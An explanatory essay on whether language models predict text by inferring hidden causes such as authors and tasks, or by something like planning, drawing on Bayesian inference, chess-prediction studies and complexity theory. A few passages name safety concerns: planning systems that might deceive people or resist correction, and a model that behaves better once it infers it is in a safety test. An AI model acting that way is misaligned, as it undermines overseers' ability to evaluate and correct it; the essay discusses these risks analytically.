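# Explaining the Past and Planning the Future in Language Models

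## What are explaining the past and planning the future, for a text predictor?

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text will continue by assigning a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. Many facts that would help with this task are not stated in the text, such as who wrote it, what the writer wanted, and what was happening in the world at the time. These facts are called hidden causes because they helped produce the text, and a predictor that infers them is explaining the past. Planning concerns the future, since a planner chooses what to do now by considering what each option would lead to. Writers on AI safety usually worry about planning in advanced systems, because a system that chooses its outputs for their effects may choose effects that nobody asked for. How far a system can get by explanation alone, and what risks it would then pose,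 is much less settled.

### How a language model works

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, traces the training of language models to a guessing game that the mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1951. One player picks a passage, the other guesses it piece by piece, and after every miss the first player reveals the right answer. Training a language model follows much the same procedure on billions of words.

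The model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Jurafsky and Martin give a simplified example with a vocabulary of four tokens. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Training compares this prediction with the actual next token and computes a penalty, the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82; if it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53. The losses along a text add up to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the whole text, so a low total means that the model gave the text a high probability. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour (billions of them in a large model), to make the loss a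 little smaller.

At every position in this procedure, the model receives the true earlier text, regardless of what it guessed before. Its outputs at this stage therefore don't affect the text it has to predict next.

A forward pass is one run of the network, from the text so far to a distribution over the next token. Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, describe as a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends it up the stack. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens but not later ones, and a small further network processes the result. Every component reads from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. Researchers often examine the residual stream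 to find out what a model has worked out. At the top, the network converts the final vector into a score for each token and the scores into probabilities. Because the number of layers is fixed, a single forward pass allows only a limited number of sequential steps, however difficult the text.

To write text, the model needs a way of picking each token. The usual method is sampling, in which the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and lower values favor the likelier tokens. In the four-token example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. A model that writes this way has to continue text containing its own outputs, which never happened in the training just described. It can also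 spread a line of reasoning too long for one forward pass over many. In a chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and later forward passes can use them.

A pretrained model, which has been trained only to predict the next token, does nothing but continue text. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early model that, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, responded with a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. The response is useless as an answer, but it reflects a reasonable guess about where such a line comes from, such as a list of exercises.

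Developers therefore train the model further. In instruction tuning, they continue the next-token training on instructions paired with good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model typically writes a whole response and receives a score for it. The score may reflect people's preferences between responses or an automatic check, for instance of the answer to a mathematics problem. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attributes a large jump in performance from the end of 2024 onwards to models that learned to think at length before answering, through a great deal of reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Reinforcement learning rewards early words for the result they helped to bring about, whereas pretraining rewards accurate prediction of text that somebody else has already finished.

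### Deduction, abduction and planning

In deduction, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. If all As are Bs, and this is an A, then it is a B. Abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to its best explanation, offers no such guarantee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of Tim and Harry, who ended their friendship after a terrible row. Someone then sees them jogging together, and we conclude that they have made up. They may instead be former business partners with financial matters to discuss. We conclude that they have made up because, if true, this would best explain the jogging, which is why philosophers also call abduction "inference to the best explanation". Induction in the narrow sense rests on frequencies alone, without appeal to explanation. For example, if we learn that 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both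 Dutch and French, and that Louise is a Flemish college student, we infer that she speaks both.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the term "abduction" and gave it a three-line schema, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* reproduces: a surprising fact, C, is observed; if a hypothesis, A, were true, C would be expected; so there is reason to suspect that A is true. Peirce mostly used the term for forming hypotheses, whereas modern authors mostly use it for judging them. In 1958 Harry Frankfurt pointed out that Peirce's schema cannot be the source of a new idea, because A already appears in the second line, so someone must have thought of it beforehand. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, includes both uses by treating abduction as two stages, generating candidate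 explanations and then selecting the most plausible.

Described this way, abduction resembles search, in the loose sense of producing candidates, scoring them and choosing by score. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz describes its function as that of a "search strategy". But people also explain things without noticing any candidates, as when a listener hears an odd remark and knows at once what the speaker meant. Some researchers in pragmatics, the branch of linguistics concerned with meaning in context, think the listener has unconsciously inferred the best explanation of why the speaker said it. The mind may compare alternatives very quickly in such cases, or long practice may let it go directly from remark to meaning, and the everyday notion of abduction covers both.

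Planning, in the ordinary sense, means choosing what to do now by considering what it would lead to. A traveller plans by working out when each of two trains would arrive and boarding the one that makes the connection. The traveller also scores candidates, but these are journeys that have not taken place, and one will take place only because the traveller chooses it.

### A chess game between unknown players

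Transcripts of chess games contain all of this on a small scale. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained small language models on 16 million games from the public website Lichess, in standard notation, with each character as a token. The models' only task was to predict the next character, and they were not given a board, the rules or an instruction to win.

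Suppose such a transcript, with no names or ratings, begins 1.e4 e5 2.Qh5 Nc6 3.Bc4. White's queen and bishop both attack f7, a weak square next to Black's king, and White threatens checkmate by capturing there with the queen. An experienced player playing Black sees this and, most naturally, blocks the queen's path with a pawn (3...g6). A beginner may well play 3...Nf6, which attacks the queen but allows checkmate on the next move.

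A predictor can deduce where the pieces stand from the rules and the moves so far. To divide its probabilities sensibly between the two replies, it also needs to estimate how strong Black is. The standard measure of strength is the Elo rating, which according to *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) normally runs from about 500 for beginners to 3000 for top professionals. Black's strength is a fact about the past, because it existed before the game began and helped produce the moves. The transcript doesn't include it, but White's early queen attack is some evidence of it, since such attacks are common among beginners and rare among masters, and chess websites tend to pair players of similar strength. The predictor also has to consider possible futures, because it needs to know whether a player of the estimated strength would foresee the capture on f7 that one reply permits and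 the other prevents.

Black is the one looking ahead. A predictor might reproduce the result by working through the variations too, or only because it was trained on many games in which beginners fell into the same trap. Its prediction could be the same either way.

Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025), in *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, made explaining the past an explicit procedure. They sorted Lichess games into seven groups by the two players' average rating, from 1000 and below to 2250 and above. On each group they trained a very simple language model, which predicts a move from at most the four moves before it. Given a new game, their program adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities each model assigned to the moves so far, as in the log loss. It picks the group whose model has the lowest total and uses that model to predict the next move. After 16 half-moves, eight by each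 player, the program picked the right group in 31.7% of games, compared with about 14% for random guessing. The program compares explanations of the past but does no planning. Its models have no board or rules, and it never computes what a move would lead to.

The accuracy is modest, and more evidence made it worse. After 100 half-moves the program was right in only 26.8% of games, and for the strongest players the figure fell from 43.3% to 15.3%. Extra evidence should not hurt, on average, if the candidate models describe the players accurately. Zhong and colleagues suspect that novices become erratic later in the game, and that experts leave the common patterns the models had learned. Bas van Fraassen described a related problem with inference to the best explanation, which is that we risk believing "the best of a bad lot" because the winning candidate beats only the candidates that somebody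 thought of. The chess program's list always included the true group, but its model of that group was too crude to stay accurate over a long game.

### What candidates and scores leave open

A conventional chess engine generates possible moves, follows each through the opponent's possible replies, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best prospects. The program of Zhong and colleagues does roughly the same with its seven groups, but it scores each group by its fit with moves already recorded, while the engine scores each move by the value of positions not yet reached. Someone who looked inside a trained network and found it comparing alternatives could not tell from that alone whether it was explaining the past or planning the future.

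Explaining the past and planning the future also mix in practice. A common way to judge a player from single moves is to measure how far each move falls short of the best one available. As *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) recounts, analysts take this measure from engines such as Stockfish, which express the shortfall in hundredths of a pawn. Because these engines find the best move largely by looking ahead, a good explanation of a finished game may include many calculations about futures that never happened. Conversely, a player planning a trap benefits from first judging how strong the opponent is. The program by Zhong and colleagues shows that a game can be explained without any look-ahead, but its accuracy is too low to suggest that this can be done well.

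It is thus an open question whether search over explanations is a separate route by which training on text could produce search-like computation inside a model. The case for a separate route is that log loss rewards finding the hidden causes of a text. When these are hard to find, comparing candidates would help, even in a model that never considers the results of its own outputs. A sceptic can answer that a trained network only maps familiar signs to familiar causes, as the listener may do with the odd remark, and that this isn't search. Another sceptic can accept that the model searches but deny that the route is separate, because people plan, so anything that explains their writing well must also be able to plan.

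The other open question is whether search over explanations would be dangerous in the way that planning may be. The usual fear is that a planning system will deceive people or resist correction if this serves the outcome it selects outputs for. Explanation looks safer because it can be done without selecting for an outcome. A program that estimates the strength of two chess players, for example, is only right or wrong about a game already under way. But what a model concludes about the past also shapes what it writes next. A model that infers that its input comes from a safety test rather than an ordinary user has only explained its input, but it may still behave better than it would have elsewhere.

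## Why does predicting text well call for inferring its hidden causes?

When a text is unsigned, a predictor has to infer from the words so far whether, for example, a novice or an expert is writing. Probability theory determines how much weight to give each kind of author given those words, and a predictor that uses other weights will usually have a higher log loss.

### Averaging over explanations

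Suppose that, before anyone reads an unsigned text, the probability that a novice wrote it is 0.6 and the probability that an expert did is 0.4. These are the prior probabilities. At a certain point, a novice would use a technical term with probability 0.1 and an expert with probability 0.4, and the text does use one. The probability that a text comes from a novice and has the term is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the probability that it comes from an expert and has the term is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The posterior probability of an expert, which takes into account the text so far, is therefore 0.16 / (0.06 + 0.16), or about 0.73. This is an application of Bayes' rule, by which the posterior probability of each hidden cause is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the observed text under that cause.

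Suppose a novice would use a particular later word with probability 0.2 and an expert would use it with probability 0.7. Before the technical term appears, the predictor should give this word a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.40. Afterwards, it should give 0.273 × 0.2 + 0.727 × 0.7, or about 0.56. The technical term has no direct influence on the later word in this example, so it changes the prediction only by providing evidence about whether the author is an expert.

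The general rule has the same form. Let h stand for a possible hidden cause. The probability that h is the true one and that a given token comes next is p(h | context) × p(next | h, context). Since exactly one of the candidates is true, adding up these products gives the probability of the token:

p(next | context) = Σₕ p(h | context) × p(next | h, context)

Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging. In *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, Chedid (2026) writes the posterior update in logarithms, where each new token adds the logarithm of the probability that a hypothesis gave it. Apart from a constant shared by all hypotheses, a hypothesis's score is thus its log prior minus its total log loss on the text so far. The chess program of Zhong and colleagues scored its candidates in the same way, without priors, but then predicted from the highest-scoring one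 alone, whereas Bayesian model averaging uses every candidate's prediction, weighted by its posterior.

### Why log loss rewards a good posterior

After the technical term, the later word appears in about 56% of cases. A predictor that gives it this probability has an expected log loss of 0.685, counting all other words as a single alternative. Ignoring the technical term and leaving the probability at 0.40 raises the expected loss to 0.739. Treating the author as certainly an expert and giving the word 0.70 raises it to 0.726. In this example, committing to the most probable explanation adds about three-quarters as much expected loss as ignoring the evidence.

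The extra loss in such cases is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the correct probabilities p and the predicted probabilities q. It is the average of log(p/q) over what actually happens, and it is zero only when p and q are equal. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, prove a corresponding result for whole sequences. If a Bayesian predictor describes the source of the data exactly, any other predictor's expected extra loss is the sum of its KL divergences from that predictor at every step. A mistaken posterior therefore raises the loss wherever it changes the prediction, but not where the possible hidden causes lead to the same next word, as when novices and experts alike write "to" after "according".

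Averaging also adds little to the loss. The average gives any text at least 0.4 times its probability under the expert hypothesis. On an expert's text, its total loss is therefore at most −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, higher than that of a predictor that used the expert hypothesis from the start, however long the text is. This guarantee depends on the candidates including the right kind of author.

### Authors and tasks as hidden causes

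Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, applies this reasoning to authors' beliefs and aims. He begins with an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 generated articles. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten statements that its single author believes, but doesn't give the author's type. Andreas trained a small LSTM on the articles, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary. He then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off a network's internal activations. From the LSTM's state at the fifth token, the probe identified the author's type with 98% accuracy.

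This is probably close to the best possible accuracy. Suppose that the two sets of statements are equally large and don't overlap, and that each statement is one token. Then an O-type author's first five statements will all come from the same set one time in 16, and the author will look like type A or type B. A third of the authors are type O, so the best possible accuracy is about 98%. The network also used what it had inferred to generate text. When Andreas set its starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

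For real text, Andreas adopts an account from philosophy in which beliefs and desires lead a person to form intentions, and intentions lead to utterances. To continue "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a language model has to predict what else a person with this odd belief would believe. Andreas also cites a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a rating was positive or negative, and fixing its value controlled the sentiment of the reviews that the network wrote. Andreas claims only that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial versions of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these affect what the models write. He doesn't attribute a single set of beliefs to the model as a whole, and he accepts that some training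 text had no intention behind it.

A task can be a hidden cause too. In-context learning happens when a model picks up a task from examples in its input while its parameters stay the same. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 predicted "Polish". *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) suggests that the model has inferred what kind of document would contain such lines. In this theory, every training document has a hidden concept, such as the usual pattern of a short biography. The concept sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unobserved states and emits a token from each.

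A list of examples is an unusual document by this standard, because biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that a model can still infer the right concept if the evidence for it within each example outweighs a bound on how much the jumps could mislead. The probability of the prompt under any wrong concept, relative to its probability under the right one, then shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. In the limit, the model's most likely answer is the best one available. The proof assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly and that the right concept occurred there.

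To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 artificial documents built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of examples in the prompt. When all the training documents came from one concept, more examples didn't improve accuracy, and in-context learning also failed for concepts absent from training. These failures fit the Bayesian account, since a predictor can't select a hypothesis it doesn't have. The account fits less well with the finding that a transformer's accuracy varied by 10 to 40% when the same four examples were reordered, although their order carried no information about the task.

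### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

Several groups extended the Bayesian account. One of them found that transformers mimic a Bayesian predictor even on classes of function absent from their training, according to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023). In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether models' predictions are consistent with one another and concluded that the models do not behave like Bayesian predictors.

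Their test uses the fact that a Bayesian can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction. In the unsigned text, the posterior for an expert is 0.73. There is a 0.32 probability that another technical term will appear at a similar point later in the text, which would raise the posterior to 0.91. Otherwise it would fall to 0.64. The average of these outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is again 0.73. Falck and colleagues apply this to exchangeable data, such as repeated tosses of one coin, where the order of the observations doesn't matter. A Bayesian who regards the data as exchangeable must give the same probability to heads on the next toss as on the hundredth toss from now. So if a model generates further tosses and takes them as input, its predictions should not change on average, a condition called the martingale property.

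Falck and colleagues had language models continue sequences of zeros and ones, numbers drawn from a bell curve, and short invented patient records. Given 50 zeros and ones, most models stayed within the range expected of Bayesian inference for the next 25 symbols, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent when the models generated 100 symbols. Every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated on the bell-curve data, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did on the patient records. Falck and colleagues concluded that their results falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They acknowledge that their datasets were small and artificial. The models also date from 2023 or earlier.

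As Falck and colleagues discuss, part of the drift arises because a model trained on all sorts of text may assign some probability, at each step, to the list of digits ending. If it has a 1% chance of switching to something else at each symbol, the chance that it does so at some point is 22% over 25 symbols and 63% over 100. They used mostly short continuations for this reason, and the bell-curve violations appeared even in those. Still, the test assumes that a model should treat the data as exchangeable. A model could have an accurate posterior over the hidden causes of web pages and fail the test because lists on web pages do change partway through.

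Chlon and colleagues concede that these findings rule out exact Bayesian inference, but they argue that the size of the errors matters more than their existence. They tested the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on series of zeros and ones, after mixing a small uniform component into its predictions. After 256 observations, its loss was only 0.011 bits per symbol higher than the ideal Bayesian predictor's. For comparison, guessing a fair coin toss gives a loss of one bit. The Qwen models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies in the data, mainly when there were few observations. The excess loss was larger on harder material. When the 7-billion-parameter version predicted the next digit in pairs of linearly related numbers, it was 0.388 bits after 25 pairs and 0.131 after 100.

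These results are compatible with those of Falck and colleagues because Chlon and colleagues score a model on data it didn't generate, whereas Falck and colleagues let the model continue from its own outputs, where small errors can accumulate. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also studied a model continuing from its own outputs, using ordinary multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered the same question repeatedly in one sequence, so it could see its earlier answers. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues point out that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't guarantee it. In normal use, a model also answers only once, before its probabilities can settle. On present evidence, models come close to Bayesian prediction in simple tasks but aren't exactly Bayesian.

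### Belief states and causal states

If each word in the unsigned text depends only on what kind of author is writing, then the number 0.73 contains everything useful for predicting the rest, and the predictor could discard the text. Such a summary is called a belief state. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn et al., 2024) defines it as a vector from which some procedure could sample the entire continuation with the correct probabilities. For real text, a belief state would also have to cover grammar, topic, names already mentioned and much else. The complete text so far is trivially a belief state, so researchers mostly look for compact ones.

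Computational mechanics, a field that the physicist James Crutchfield and colleagues developed from the late 1980s, defines the smallest summary of a context that keeps everything useful for prediction. Two contexts belong to the same causal state if every possible continuation has the same probability after one as after the other. For instance, if a technical term and two plain words are equally informative in any order, all three orders lead to the same posterior and belong to the same causal state. A predictor needs to know only which causal state it is in. Despite the name, a causal state is a class of contexts and need not match any particular cause in the world.

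Good prediction therefore doesn't require a true account of where a text came from. Suppose the experts include professors and engineers who would use the same words with the same probabilities. Nobody could then tell them apart by their writing, and a predictor would do just as well without distinguishing them. One predictor might also attribute technical terms to an expert author, and another predictor might attribute them to a specialist journal with strict editors. If both assign the same probabilities, they have the same log loss, and training gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

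A transformer also doesn't have to form a compact belief state at each position. After "according", it can predict "to" without representing anything about the author, although the author's expertise will matter again a few words later. Hu and colleagues prove that a network can predict every next token perfectly even though the vector it computes its probabilities from is not a belief state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) attribute this to attention in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. Because a transformer can look up earlier tokens at any point, next-token training doesn't reward it for compressing the past into one summary. The theorem shows only that such networks are possible, not what trained networks do, and researchers have found belief states inside some small transformers. It also concerns only the final vector at one position, so the missing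 information may be available elsewhere in the network.

Teoh and colleagues therefore add a second training task, in which a small auxiliary network predicts the transformer's final vector at the next position from the current final vector and the next token. They prove that if both tasks succeed perfectly, the final vector must be a belief state, because it is enough to generate the rest of the text by alternately producing a token and updating the vector. They report better results in language modelling, reasoning and planning than with ordinary training.

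Ordinary next-token training can also fail to find the best predictor. Hu and colleagues study a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a starting point and the model must write out the one that reaches a given goal. The input lists every link, so it determines the right path. But during training the model is always given the correct path so far, and after the first step it can copy the only link that leads onward. Ordinary transformers soon learn to copy these later steps but choose the first at random, so with five paths they succeed at most a fifth of the time. Hu and colleagues argue that a transformer could represent the solution, but that training can hardly find it once the model has learned this shortcut. Their own model, which also learns to predict text backwards, solved every version they tried.

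### The same predictions from different computations

A predictor can be perfect without computing the sum in the identity. For example, if a coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian probability that the next toss is heads is an average over infinitely many possible biases. But after k heads in n tosses, this average equals (k + 1) / (n + 2), which a program can calculate by counting heads and tosses, without representing any hypothesis about the coin.

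In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) keep to this distinction when they use Bayes' rule. They claim only that a language model should behave much like a system that computes a prior and a likelihood, not that it computes them. They reasoned that a model deciphering a coded message would favor answers that are probable as ordinary text, even though the code allows only one answer. As they predicted, GPT-4 deciphered a simple code with 51% accuracy when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one.

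Models with similar losses can behave differently on unusual input. In one comparison by Xie and colleagues, a 12-layer transformer and an LSTM had almost the same loss on documents of the kind they were trained on (1.33 and 1.35), but the transformer answered 81% of the in-context questions correctly and the LSTM answered 96%.

The identity holds even when nobody could compute the sum. In Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that Chedid describes, the hypotheses are all the computer programs that could have produced the data, and shorter programs have higher priors. The method has strong guarantees of accuracy for any computable source, but no algorithm can compute its predictions exactly. Much smaller problems can also be infeasible in practice. For example, a text might give the output of a hash function and then the input. Predicting the input would require reversing the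 function, which is very hard even though computing it is easy.

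## When does inferring a hidden cause take search?

Inferring a hidden cause doesn't always require search, even when there are many possible explanations. A predictor of coin tosses can average over infinitely many possible biases just by counting heads. But recovering a text from its hash seems to require trying one text after another. Most hidden causes fall between these extremes, and how many of them require search depends partly on what counts as search.

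### What counts as search

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave an influential definition of an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans, strategies or similar things for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. They wanted the definition because a trained network might search for something its developers never intended. Their list doesn't mention explanations, but a network that compared possible authors by how well each accounted for the text would seem to qualify.

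Selection can be measured in bits, where each bit halves the space of possibilities, so picking one explanation out of 1,024 takes ten bits. The number of bits doesn't show how the selection happened. A doctor who recognises measles at a glance has narrowed down the possible diseases as much as one who went through them all.

Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, distinguishes two ways of reaching an answer. A direct optimizer works out a solution to the particular problem it faces, as a chess engine does when it builds a tree of moves from the current position. An amortised optimizer uses a function, learned from many problems and their solutions, that maps a new problem directly to a probable solution. The term comes from amortised inference in statistics, where learning the function takes a lot of computation but each use takes little.

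For example, let q_θ(h) be an approximate posterior over hidden causes, with adjustable numbers θ. Direct inference solves a new minimisation problem for every text x:

θ(x) = argmin_θ KL(q_θ(h) ‖ p(h | x))

Amortised inference trains a network f once, on many texts, so that f(x) is usually close to θ(x). For each new text x, it then only has to compute f(x). Millidge counts nearly all supervised learning as amortised, including next-token prediction, because a forward pass maps the input directly to probabilities. But he accepts that training could produce a direct optimizer inside the network, if solving each problem from scratch is the best way to get the right answer.

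The boundary between search and other kinds of computation is hard to draw. A detective who rules out everyone who was abroad on the day of the crime is searching, but never considers most of the suspects individually. Gradient descent, the usual algorithm for training networks, keeps adjusting a single candidate. A definition loose enough to cover both might also cover a thermostat, which could be described as searching over "warmer" and "cooler". A network limited to a few steps may also approximate a long search with a short series of rules of thumb. It may therefore be easier to look inside a network for particular operations, such as scoring two explanations against the same evidence, than for search in general.

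### From shared authorship to hash functions

Suppose the novice and the expert from the earlier example write a document together, and after each sentence there is a 10% chance that the other one takes over. If the probability that the expert wrote the last sentence is 0.73, the probability that the expert writes the next one is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.68. If that sentence then uses a technical term, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 0.90. After 20 sentences there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible histories of who wrote what. The predictor doesn't need to list them, because its probability that the expert wrote the current sentence is a belief state. This setup is a hidden Markov model, and with m possible states each update takes roughly m² multiplications, however long the document is.

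Finding the single most probable history also takes little computation. At each sentence, the predictor can keep only the most probable history that ends with the novice and the most probable one that ends with the expert. This procedure, the Viterbi algorithm, is search in the loose sense, because it compares candidates by score, but the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

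An engineer's log might describe the symptoms of a broken server and then name the faults responsible. If there are 20 possible faults, each present or absent independently of the others, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations. But if each symptom depends on only one fault, the posterior factorises, which means the probability of any combination is the product of the probabilities for the individual faults. The predictor then needs only 20 separate updates.

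This no longer works when faults share symptoms. Suppose a full disk and faulty memory occur independently, each with a prior probability of 0.1, and the server crashes if it has either fault but not otherwise. After a crash, the probability of each fault rises to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. If we then learn from the log that the disk was full, the probability of faulty memory falls back to 0.1, although nobody has examined the memory. When many faults share many symptoms, the obvious method is to score every combination, and each additional fault doubles the number of combinations.

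Even so, the number of candidates is a poor guide to difficulty. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, which allows about 4 × 10²⁶ keys. People solve such ciphers as newspaper puzzles, because a partly correct key gives partly readable text, so they can keep what works and change the rest. A good hash function turns a text into a short string of characters in one quick calculation, but the slightest change to the text gives an unrelated string, so there is no way to tell that a guess is partly correct. If n bits of the text are unknown, recovering them takes up to 2ⁿ trials. With 88 unknown bits, there are about as many candidates as the cipher has keys, and a computer testing a billion per second would need nearly ten billion years to try them all.

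### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues that training on human text doesn't limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote it. Someone who posts a list of hashes, each followed by its text, only has to run the hash function, but a model predicting the text from the hash would have to reverse it. Similarly, it is easy to multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but very hard to predict the primes from the product. Yudkowsky concludes that predicting a text can take more intelligence than producing it.

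Yudkowsky's other examples are closer to ordinary text. Scientists writing a paper can copy down the results of their experiment, whereas a predictor has to work out what they were. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake someone will make requires detailed knowledge of that person. He also imagines a person who is asked for random words and says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", and a very powerful mind that had given "mongo" a probability of 20% in advance. He argues that saying the word is easy, so most of the difficulty in predicting it would lie in figuring out exactly who was talking. He doesn't suggest that GPT-4 could do this.

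In the most substantial replies to the post, commenters accept that perfect prediction would require more than human ability, but question what this implies about actual models. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a version of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in a sense is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a program can win a third of its games by playing at random. We can therefore infer little about a system that does a task imperfectly from how hard it is to do the task perfectly.

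Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, argues that a predictor with limited capacity would do best to use that capacity where it reduces the loss most, so it wouldn't devote much to lists of random words. It also wouldn't devote capacity to predicting people's random slips, though it might predict their systematic errors by reproducing the reasoning that leads to them.

Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, argues that the extra difficulty comes from the order in which texts present things. If a text always gave causes before effects, he argues, a model trained to predict it wouldn't do better than the process that produced it. But texts often give the outcome first. If a page lists the output of a logic circuit before the input, a perfect predictor would have to find inputs that produce a given output, and a fast general method for this would also solve every other problem whose solutions are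 quick to check. Shlomi thinks log loss would reward such a method, but he doesn't expect future models to have one because of the limits of training and architecture.

### How hard explanation and planning are in general

Complexity theory describes how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A fast method for solving any NP-hard problem could be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

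In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects, such as the server's faults and symptoms, together with the probability of each effect given its direct causes. Dan Roth showed in 1996 that exact inference is as hard as counting all the solutions to a puzzle, which is believed to be harder than finding one. This matters for text prediction because a model gets lower log loss by averaging over all the explanations than by finding only the best one. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating the correct probability to within a fixed margin is NP-hard in general.

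In 1991, Tom Bylander and colleagues proved that finding the best explanation in abduction is NP-hard in general. They defined the best explanation as the most plausible combination of hypotheses that accounts for all the data. The problem is hard partly because hypotheses can exclude one another or cancel one another's effects. Requiring the most plausible explanation also adds difficulty, even when finding any explanation can be easy.

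Bylander published a corresponding result for classical planning in 1994. A classical planner knows the starting state and the exact effect of every action, and has to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Deciding whether such a sequence exists is PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most researchers believe that such problems are harder than puzzles whose solutions can be checked quickly, partly because the shortest plan can be astronomically long. If we only allow plans of moderate length, planning becomes NP-complete, and so no harder than the hardest of those puzzles. Complexity theory therefore doesn't support the simple claim that explanation is easy and planning is hard.

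These results concern the hardest cases, and many networks of causes are much easier. For example, exact inference is usually fast if there is only one path between any two parts of the network. The results also don't show that a model must search. Both a learned mapping and a search will fail on a large enough instance of a hard problem, so search is most useful for instances that are too unfamiliar for the mapping but small enough to work through.

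### What a fixed number of layers allows

A search procedure can be short to describe but slow to run. For example, a general method for solving mazes takes less space to write down than a list of every turn on a long path through one maze, but following the list is faster. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect training that favors compact solutions to encourage search, and limits on running time to discourage it. A transformer's fixed number of layers is one such limit.

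William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a precise version of this limit in 2023. With realistic numerical precision, one forward pass can compute only what a certain class of circuits can compute. These circuits can have more units for longer inputs, but not more successive layers. If a standard conjecture is true, one pass therefore can't solve some problems that involve no search, such as tracking the order of five cups through an unlimited number of shuffles. The limit is less severe for inputs of realistic length. A network can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which covers 1,024 shuffles in ten rounds.

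A fixed number of layers doesn't rule out a short search, because a network can score many candidates in parallel, but the number of units limits how many. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and the small network in each has 49,152 units, for a total of about 4.7 million. Even if each combination needed only one unit, scoring every combination of 20 possible faults at a single position would take up more than a fifth of these units, and 23 faults would need more than the model has. Refining candidates over several rounds is harder still, because each layer has its own parameters, so training would have to build the scoring procedure separately in every layer that uses it.

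Millidge concludes that current architectures make it quite difficult for a powerful direct optimizer to form within a forward pass. A reader of his post replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs, and that one might well exist in the very large space of networks without loops. The limits above support Millidge's conclusion for long searches, but the reader could still be right about searches that compare only a few candidates.

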